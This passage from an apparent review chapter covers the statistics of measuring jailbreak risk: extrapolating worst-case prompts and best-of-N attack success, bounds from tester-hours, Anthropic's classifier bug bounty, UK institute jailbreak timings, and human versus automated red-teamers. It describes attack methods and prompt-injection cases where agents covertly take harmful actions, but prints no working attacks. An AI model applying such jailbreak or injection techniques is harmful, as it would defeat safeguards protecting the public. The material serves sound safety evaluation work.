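2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), with natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −2.22 for a probability of 1 in 10,000, −1.53 for 1 in 100 and 0.37 for 1 in 2.
3. Keep the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 represents roughly one prompt in 1,000, the next highest one in 500, and so on.
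4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment. The forecast score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the line puts the elicitation probability p at 0.1 percent for the one-in-100 prompt and 1 percent for the one-in-1,000 prompt. Between the two, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a factor of 1.5. Because the line is straight on the score scale, −log p falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then 4.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13 percent for the worst of 100,000, even though no prompt in the test failed more than about 1 percent of the time.

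The justification for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a nearly straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with other regularities in language models that their scores should follow this pattern, but they don't prove it. The case for the method therefore depends on how accurate its forecasts were.

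In the main experiment, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the probability that the target model would write one fixed sentence containing harmful information. This takes much less compute than sampling, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. They fitted the line to evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

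Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 percent were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, or over a thousandfold.

The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method still underestimated the true risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

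Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when users send each of n prompts once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i. This chance can be high even when every prompt is very unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

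A smaller experiment came closer to real testing. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for keywords indicating useful harmful information. In some cases, no prompt in the evaluation set succeeded more than half the time, but one in the larger deployment set did. The method predicted this 75 percent of the time. The deployment set had at most 10,000 prompts, so the extrapolation was shorter here.

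These results are limited evidence about attackers because Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. A real attacker who changes approach after each refusal soon stops sending prompts like those in the test. The experiments also covered at most about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but they had no data at that scale to show that the line stays straight.

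### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker with a single aim can also keep trying the same request until an attempt works. Researchers write the attack success rate with N attempts per request as ASR@N. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for predicting ASR@N at large N from a small number of attempts.

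They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, θ, and that these chances follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. All N attempts at a request fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaged over the Beta distribution, the share of requests for which every attempt fails is close to a constant times N^(−α) when N is large. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same rule for repeated attempts to solve problems.

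The parameter α reflects how many requests are very hard to break. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with a success chance below about 1/N. A small α means that there are many of these, so the success rate climbs slowly. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their own formula gives the opposite.) Dividing the unbroken share at N attempts by the share at n attempts removes the constant and leaves

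ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack breaks 60 percent of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Increasing the attempts to 10,000 multiplies the unbroken 40 percent by (1/100)^0.3, or about 0.25, which leaves about 10 percent unbroken and an attack success rate of about 90 percent. By the same formula, the attacker needs about 102,000 attempts per request to reach 95 percent. The result depends heavily on α, which testers have to estimate. With an α of 0.2, the success rate at 10,000 attempts would be 84 percent, and with 0.4 it would be 94 percent.

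Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They combined three automated attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, and made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true success rates for up to 1,000 attempts. They then predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts from a random 100. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve results it reports average 1.66.)

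The baseline does badly because it treats each request's observed success rate as exact. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, it predicts that every later attempt will fail too. A developer who takes 100 failed attempts as proof of safety makes the same mistake. In one case the true rate was 92.6 percent, while the baseline predicted 77.2 percent and SABER predicted 89.4 percent.

The number of attempts also changed which attack succeeded more often. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the text of a request worked less often than adding a specially generated ending on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. A test that allows one attempt per request would therefore rank the two attacks incorrectly for an attacker willing to make 15.

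The Beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations. It failed in some combinations where too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1, although the predictions there were still fairly accurate. How testers fit the curve also matters. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which also uses a Beta distribution to extrapolate success rates, criticises an earlier method for using an estimator designed for a different distribution.

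A more basic problem is that a Beta distribution assumes every request breaks eventually, while in practice a filter may block some requests every time. If 20 percent of the requests in the worked example were unbreakable, and α for the rest were still 0.3, the success rate at 10,000 attempts would be about 75 percent instead of 90. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for unbreakable requests, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 100,000. They also report that their remaining errors tended to be underestimates, and they had true rates to compare with their estimates only up to 1,000 attempts, a tenth of the number in the worked example.

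### More prompts or more samples per prompt

Testers who can collect only a fixed number of replies can sample many prompts a few times each or a few prompts many times each. The better choice depends on what they want to estimate.

To estimate the average failure rate over a kind of prompt, testing more prompts is nearly always better than sampling each prompt more times. Replies to the same prompt share its elicitation probability, so they carry overlapping information. *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that under a Beta distribution the correlation between two attempts at the same problem is 1/(α + β + 1). For the random-text attack on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues fitted an α of 0.37 and a β of 2.14 with one of the judges, which gives a correlation of 0.28. After correcting for this correlation with the design effect, 7,950 attempts, made up of 50 at each of 159 requests, are equivalent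 to only about 530 independent trials. Five attempts at each of 1,590 requests give the same total but are equivalent to about 3,700. Adding more attempts at the same 159 requests can never raise their equivalent above about 560.

Broadwater's design collects 100 replies per prompt, which gives a fairly precise failure rate for each prompt, but it includes only five prompts in each risk category. Even if testers knew that all five never failed, the 95 percent confidence bound would still allow up to 45 percent of the other prompts in the category to be unsafe.

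To predict how success grows with repeated attempts, testers need to try requests more than once, because single attempts don't show how the chance of success varies between requests. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the same number of attempts. With about 800 attempts in total, 80 requests with ten attempts each gave an average error of 2.98 points, while 40 requests with 20 attempts and 159 requests with five gave 3.46 and 3.42. With about 8,000 attempts, the errors ranged only from 2.15 to 2.27, and the lowest came from using the most requests. Their table overstates both totals tenfold. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise at about ten attempts per request.

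Forecasts of the worst prompt depend on the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling every prompt a few times, then dropping those unlikely to be among the highest, so that most samples come from the most dangerous prompts.

Sampling one prompt many times gives a precise failure rate only for that exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to make it more effective, could change its chance of getting a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Ten thousand samples of one wording may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

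### Prompts outside the sample

Extrapolation from a sample works only if the sample contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment with 90,000 prompts will contain about nine. If the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and extending the line through them gives a forecast that is far too low, even though the testers drew their prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts.

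Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed this problem and tested Jones and colleagues' forecast on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. They measured risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, which is a crude proxy for harm but easy to calculate. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models.

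In one example, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical. But the error occurred even though they had split one set of prompts at random, with no change in users or attacks between test and deployment.

Their analysis also suggests why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. With ten points, random variation tends to make the fitted line too steep, which raises the forecast. A tail of unusually high scores, or a rare kind of prompt missing from the sample, lowers it. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the prompts, so a developer can't assume that the 34 percent rate of underestimates will hold for a different chatbot.

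Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can succeed if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose retraining the model so that its risk scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, retraining one small model reduced its squared forecast error by a factor of 3.3 in the median case. But the retraining needs a large set of prompts that includes the rare kinds, so it offers little help against an attack nobody has thought of.

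An attack invented after the test is even harder to account for, because no amount of sampling from the old attacks would have included it. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters apply only to the requests and the combination of attack, model and judge that produced them. Based on their data, testers who had tried only the generated-ending attack on GPT-4.1-mini would have predicted a success rate of 74 percent at 1,000 attempts, close to the true rate of 75 percent for that attack. But the random-text attack reached 93 percent on the same requests, which the testers could not have predicted from their results with the first attack.

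## Timed campaigns by human testers

People who test a chatbot by hand can invent attacks as they go instead of relying on prewritten prompts. But their results are hard to count, because an adaptive tester's whole campaign may amount to a single trial. Developers and institutes therefore often report how many hours testers worked and, if anyone broke the system, how long it took.

### The bound per tester-hour

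*Time to first success* is the number of hours that testers spend on a system before one of them reaches a stated goal, such as a universal jailbreak. The simplest model assumes the same success rate, λ (lambda), for every hour of work. If each very short slice of time counts as a trial, the chance of no success in T hours is e^(−λT), and the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is

λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

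This is the rule of three with hours in place of trials. Testers who work for 3,000 hours without a success have excluded only rates above one success per 1,000 hours. At exactly that rate, one attacker working a 40-hour week would have a 4 percent chance of success. With a hundred such attackers, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one succeeded within the week.

The time a tester takes to succeed gives an estimate of the failure rate, but an estimate from a single success is very rough. If a tester breaks a system after seven hours, the 95 percent interval for the average time to break it runs from about 2 hours to about 276.

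Testers who don't succeed also provide information. Suppose five people get ten hours each, and two of them succeed, after three and six hours. The average of those two times is 4.5 hours, which ignores the 30 hours the other three spent without success. Under the constant-rate model, the right estimate divides all 39 hours by the two successes, which gives one success per 19.5 hours.

### Unequal hours

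Real testers don't have a constant success rate, partly because they differ in skill. Suppose one person in a hundred can break a system and the rest never will. A campaign of 183 people then has a 16 percent chance of including nobody who can, and more hours from the same people would not help. Counting people is therefore safer than counting hours. If all 183 fail, the upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed in the same time is 1.6 percent.

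Testers also improve with practice, and may spend their first ten hours learning what the system blocks before they become effective at making it fail. In that case, a campaign totaling 3,000 hours would get past the learning stage if ten people worked 300 hours each, but not if 3,000 people worked one hour each.

Whether testers share their findings matters too. If they work separately, many will begin with the same published attacks, and the hundredth attempt at one of these adds almost no information. If they share a promising lead, several successes may come from one discovery, so they are no longer independent.

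Finally, some recorded hours are idle. A tester may leave the chat window open during lunch or spend an afternoon on questions unrelated to the goal. If half of 3,000 recorded hours were idle, the bound would rise from one success per 1,000 hours to one per 500.

### Anthropic's campaign against a prototype

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large campaign against a prototype built by Anthropic. The prototype combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one that screened users' messages and one that screened the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block.

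Anthropic ran the campaign through the company HackerOne as a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced testers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, having sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got the system to answer. It paid out $95,000 in total.

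Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A judge model scored each answer against key points taken from the replies of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average of those replies. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

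None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the judge required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs and calibrated them against a survey of participants. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but they warn that the self-reported hours may have inflated it. If the mean is accurate, the upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. For the low and high ends of the interval, the upper bounds are one per 1,100 hours and one per 2,500 hours.

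That bound applies to a prototype whose classifiers Anthropic had set so strictly that it refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic. A filter that strict will also block many attacks, so the campaign is weak evidence about any product that people would want to use.

The finding that there were no universal jailbreaks also depends on excluding one report. The report seemed at first to contain one, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues had good reason to exclude it from a test of the classifiers, but it would have counted as a failure in a test of the whole product.

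Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries against other versions of the system. The model without any safeguards gave a qualifying answer to about 16 percent of them, the model with its usual safety training to 14 percent, and the model with both classifiers to 0.5 percent. The classifiers made a large difference, but about five in six of these queries failed even against the unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues think this was probably because the participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. A timed campaign by the same people against the model without classifiers would have been a better positive control, because it would have shown how fast the participants could break a weaker system.

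Willison (2025) criticised the goal on his weblog, arguing that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The campaign did find such gaps, with participants answering the easiest question in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that a novice needs detailed and reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. If an attacker had a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6 percent. This argument is reasonable for a novice, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who already knows nine of the steps. It also assumes that the steps are independent, when an attack that works for one may well work for the next.

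### The public demonstration

The web page Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of a second test, which the company opened to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The two campaigns compare as follows:

| | Prototype campaign | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
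| Forbidden questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One resubmission | An automated grader |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. Its progress chart shows 339 users passing the first question. Anthropic also reports 339 participants, so that count seems to leave out people who never passed a question.

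Anthropic does not state which classifiers it used in the demonstration. The paper describes an updated version that also covered chemical weapons and guarded a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. If the demonstration used it, participants faced a system much closer to a usable product than the prototype was.

The two results don't show that the later system was weaker. If both systems had the same success rate per hour and the two campaigns together produced one universal jailbreak, there would be a 44 percent chance that it came in the demonstration. The first campaign's upper bound on that rate also allowed for more than two successes in another 3,700 hours.

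The timing of the successes casts more doubt on the assumption of a constant rate. If participants spread their hours evenly over the week and the rate never changed, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would be less than 1 percent. Participants may have improved with practice. Anthropic also announced cash prizes only on the third day, and passing all eight questions takes time. If the company had stopped after five days, it could have reported about 2,600 hours without a success and an upper bound of one success per 880 hours. Over the next two days, participants passed all eight questions about once per 260 hours.

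Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader quickly told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found. The first difference matters less for hacking requests, because an attacker can often run the code immediately to see whether it works.

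### Expert times from the UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models in cooperation with their developers, timed its own experts' attacks on two systems released six months apart (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the first system, and more than seven hours on the second. The first jailbreak worked on 98 percent of requests and the second on 89 percent.

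The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The two times alone don't establish that, because the institute describes the models only as two leading systems, without stating that one company made both. It also found more than a tenfold difference between two recent models from different providers, so some of the 40-fold difference could be between companies.

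Each figure is also a single measurement. If both systems had been equally hard to break, and times followed the constant-rate model, the second would by chance take at least 42 times as long as the first in one comparison out of 43. The systems probably did differ in difficulty, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 1.1-fold to about 1,600-fold.

The two times also measured different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert used a publicly known vulnerability, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. In the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. The comparison does show that the old attack was no longer enough, which is practical progress.

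Protection also varied widely within a single model. The institute's experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another category of harm. A developer that published only its longest time would give a very misleading picture of its protection against other harms. Times also differed between models. The experts needed about 20 minutes for a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

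The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, attributes the gains in resistance to engineering investment instead.

If the prototype in Anthropic's first campaign had been as easy to break as the system that took seven hours, and only 47 of the campaign's 4,720 hours had come from people as good as the institute's experts, the chance of no success would have been about 1 in 800. So either the prototype was much harder to break, which is plausible given how much it refused, or hardly anyone in the campaign worked at the experts' level.

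In 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the institute from verifying the final safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that jailbreaking OpenAI's newest ChatGPT took about six hours, probably in the same test.

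OpenAI also says the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its separate external campaigns. This is a useful check on the repairs, but those attacks were already known, so it is little evidence of how long it would take to find a new one. The six-hour figure also doesn't continue the earlier series, because it is for cyber requests and the seven-hour figure was for biological requests.

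According to the security vendor Penligent's second-hand account of OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks the institute reported, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

*Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't extend the series either, because they measure the share of attempts that failed in a set of tests. That share can rise a great deal without showing how many hours an expert would need to find an attack outside the set.

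### Higher costs and copied attacks

When a first success takes longer, attackers have to spend more, and some will give up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) states this cost in dollars. OpenAI describes the safeguards on GPT-5.6 as making prohibited activity more difficult, uncertain and detectable. For biological weapons, it expects attackers to need repeated help over many steps, so frequent refusals and account bans would slow them down. Each extra hour also gives the company another chance to notice the attacker. The AI Security Institute likewise argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare.

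These results don't rule out a working attack. The system that took the institute's expert more than seven hours to break was vulnerable the whole time.

Hours of human work are also an inconsistent measure of effort. The New York Times reports that testers at the AI Security Institute used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused their requests, so one hour of an expert's time can include far more attempts than a person could type. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

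The time needed to discover an attack also falls mainly on the first attacker. Suppose one expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and publishes it, and 1,000 people then use it after five minutes of preparation each. The average time per successful user, including the expert's seven hours, is under six minutes. The institute's 10-minute result used a published jailbreak of this kind, and the system that took seven hours to break could take 10 minutes once somebody posted the new attack online.

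Developers can repair the weakness if they learn about it and still control the model. They can't recall copies of downloadable weights that people already have. Even when a chatbot runs on the developer's own computers, how much of the time it is vulnerable depends on how long attackers take to find an attack and how long the developer takes to repair it. If attackers need one day to find a new attack after each repair, and the developer needs seven days to notice and fix it, a working attack will exist on seven days out of every eight.

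## Comparisons of novice, expert and automated testers

A campaign's total hours don't show how skilled its testers were, since a beginner's hour counts the same as a specialist's. Calling the testers "experts" is also too vague, because a tester can be an expert in one area the test requires and know nothing about another.

### What a tester can be expert in

*Attack skill* is the ability to make a model do what its developer has ruled out. Testers who lack it may never trigger the failures they are testing for. *Subject knowledge* helps a tester ask the right questions and recognise a bad answer. *Knowledge of the users* covers their language, slang and circumstances. If nobody on the team knows how teenagers write about fasting, the testers may never start the conversations in which the chatbot would encourage it.

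Researchers have mostly measured attack skill, but an experiment in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) hints that subject knowledge also matters. Li and colleagues asked experienced attackers without technical training in biosecurity to recover hazardous biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The testers found this hard to do within the main experiment's 30-minute limit, so Li and colleagues dropped the limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The success rate was still lower than for any defence in the main experiment. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need experience of the subject, but the comparison can't confirm this because the questions and the defence were different too.

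The evidence on knowledge of the users is even more indirect. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) tested automated attackers that played characters. Attackers playing expert testers had a success rate of 16 percent, about 45 percent higher than that of an existing automated method. Those playing ordinary users succeeded less often than that method, but their prompts were more varied. A model playing a stay-at-home mother has no experience of being one, so this is a poor substitute for testing with real users. Still, a developer who chose testers only by their success rate would lose some of that variety.

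### Novices and experts in 2024

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed those who answered 1 to 5 as novices and the rest as experts, with 46 in each group. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their attacks. Everyone was asked to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story, and could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

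The researchers scored the replies by hand, with 0 for a refusal and 2 or 3 for a detailed answer, and compared each person's best score and total score. Experts tended to do better on both, and some novices never got past a refusal. Most novices (39 of 46) started by simply making the forbidden request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and this never worked. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to the best scores, although a study this size could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

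Yu and colleagues conclude that people often succeeded regardless of their expertise. Their results show that a novice could break GPT-3.5, but also that experts did better. It is unclear how much of that advantage came from skill, since anyone who kept going for longer could add more successes to their total. Participants also rated their own expertise, and GPT-3.5 was much easier to break than current chatbots, which probably made the groups look more alike than they would today.

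The novices did have the advantage of more varied prompts, whereas nearly all the experts imitated published jailbreaks to some degree. Some novices invented a new kind of pretext, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer. A team of experts who have all read the same forums could easily miss an attack like that.

### People and automated attacks

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues compared human testers with automated ones on 240 requests from HarmBench. The targets were four defences built on the small model Llama-3-8B. Most of the human testers had tested at least three leading language models before release.

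Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer checked every claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester started again and a second reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then screened every success the reviewers approved.

On the three defences that anyone can download, human testers succeeded on between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points more of the requests than six automated attacks did, even though the automated attacks were credited with a success if any of the six worked. On the fourth defence, Cygnet, human testers succeeded on 70.4 percent of requests, while its developers had reported that no automated attack succeeded. Li and colleagues caution against comparing these two results directly because the tests were set up differently.

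The gap between human and automated success rates partly reflects how the tests were set up. Up to three people could work on a request, so the human success rate is higher than one person's would be. People could also hold long conversations, and about 92 percent of their successes took more than one turn, while the automated attacks had a single turn and default settings. The defences also ranked differently against people than against automated attacks, which is more useful to know when interpreting an automated test that found no failures. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than one of the other defences, but people broke Cygnet more often than that defence.

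Automated attackers have improved since then. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and reached success rates above 90 percent against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

Researchers also compared a program with people in 29 scenarios of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending an email) reads while working for someone else. The people were entrants in an online competition with over 500 participants.

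| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The best participant beat the program by only about two scenarios. The program attempted each scenario only once, while many people tried each one, so the crowd's perfect score partly reflects its size. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites other work in which the most capable models attacked about as well as experienced people. People therefore led in 2024 partly because the programs were weak.

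Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) claim a clear advantage for automation in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on a platform run by their security firm, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked only by hand.

Users in this uncontrolled comparison chose their own methods, and the more skilled or determined ones may have been more likely to write a program. The classification also favoured automation. Mulla and colleagues began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so many people who gave up early counted as failed manual testers. Differences in persistence probably explain part of the 22-point gap.

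*AIRTBench* (2025) found that AI agents solved in minutes some challenges that had taken people many hours. On one challenge, people took an average of 41.6 hours and models took 0.4 to 1.4 minutes. The human times probably include nights and weekends, since the longest average was 2,440 hours, or more than three months. No agent solved the challenge with that longest average, although some people had, so automated testing alone would have missed that weakness.

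### Targets more capable than their testers

Testers may also become less effective because their targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues studied this using language models as attackers, so they could compare each attacker's ability directly with its target's. They removed the safety training from 22 models and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests, using four published attack methods. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

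Better attackers succeeded more often, and success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score x, written as a fraction, to logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. The *capability gap*, δ, is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. Across most of their targets, the median trend was

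logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

They use this line to forecast the success of a human tester, whom they assume would score 89.8 percent on MMLU-Pro. It gives these success rates against targets of different ability:

| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

If this is right, a test that finds no failures becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve and the testers stay the same. Suppose a team's chance of breaking an unsafe system falls from 64 to 11 percent, and the team never breaks an acceptable one. Finding no failures used to multiply the odds that the system was unsafe by 0.36, but now it multiplies them by 0.89, which is close to no evidence. A developer who saw fewer failures in each new model might think the models were getting safer when the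 testers were only getting worse at finding failures.

A harder target is still safer against an attacker of fixed ability. The danger comes from attackers who are more capable than the testers, including people who use a newer model. A clean result can therefore go out of date even if the developer never changes the chatbot, and Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing deployed systems again whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

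The forecast for people is speculative, because no people took part in the study and an exam score is a crude measure of their ability to attack. Among the models, attack success correlated most strongly with social science scores, which may reflect skill at persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people also learn during a campaign and reuse what works. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training.

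Results from large competitions also suggest that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only −0.31 between 13 models' scores on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks on them. The correlation was not statistically significant, and it would explain about 10 percent of the variation, the same share that the AI Security Institute reported for its own tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports only a limited correlation, based on running selected attacks from another competition against 19 models. I would treat the capability gap as a reason to check whether human testers can still break a comparable system, not as proof that they can't.

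### Crowds and a few strong testers

Competitions are one way to find skilled testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a month-long competition in 2025 that offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition, with $40,000 in prizes, that focused on instructions hidden in emails, code and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

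The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of both the attempts and the successes. Participants averaged 19 successes each overall, but those 50 averaged about 152 and the other 414 averaged 2.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. But if the people who made the most attempts also had the most successes, their success rate per attempt was roughly 3 percent, about the same as everyone else's. They may have stood out mainly because they made many more attempts, or they may have been more skilled but chosen harder targets. Mulla and colleagues found similar inequality on their platform, where the median user made 18 attempts, one user made 37,698, and 41 percent of users never solved a challenge.

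Differences in skill show most clearly in the attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in several scenarios and on several models. Four participants each produced one of these families alone. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If the participant who produced it had not entered, the organisers might have missed the most widely applicable attack in the competition.

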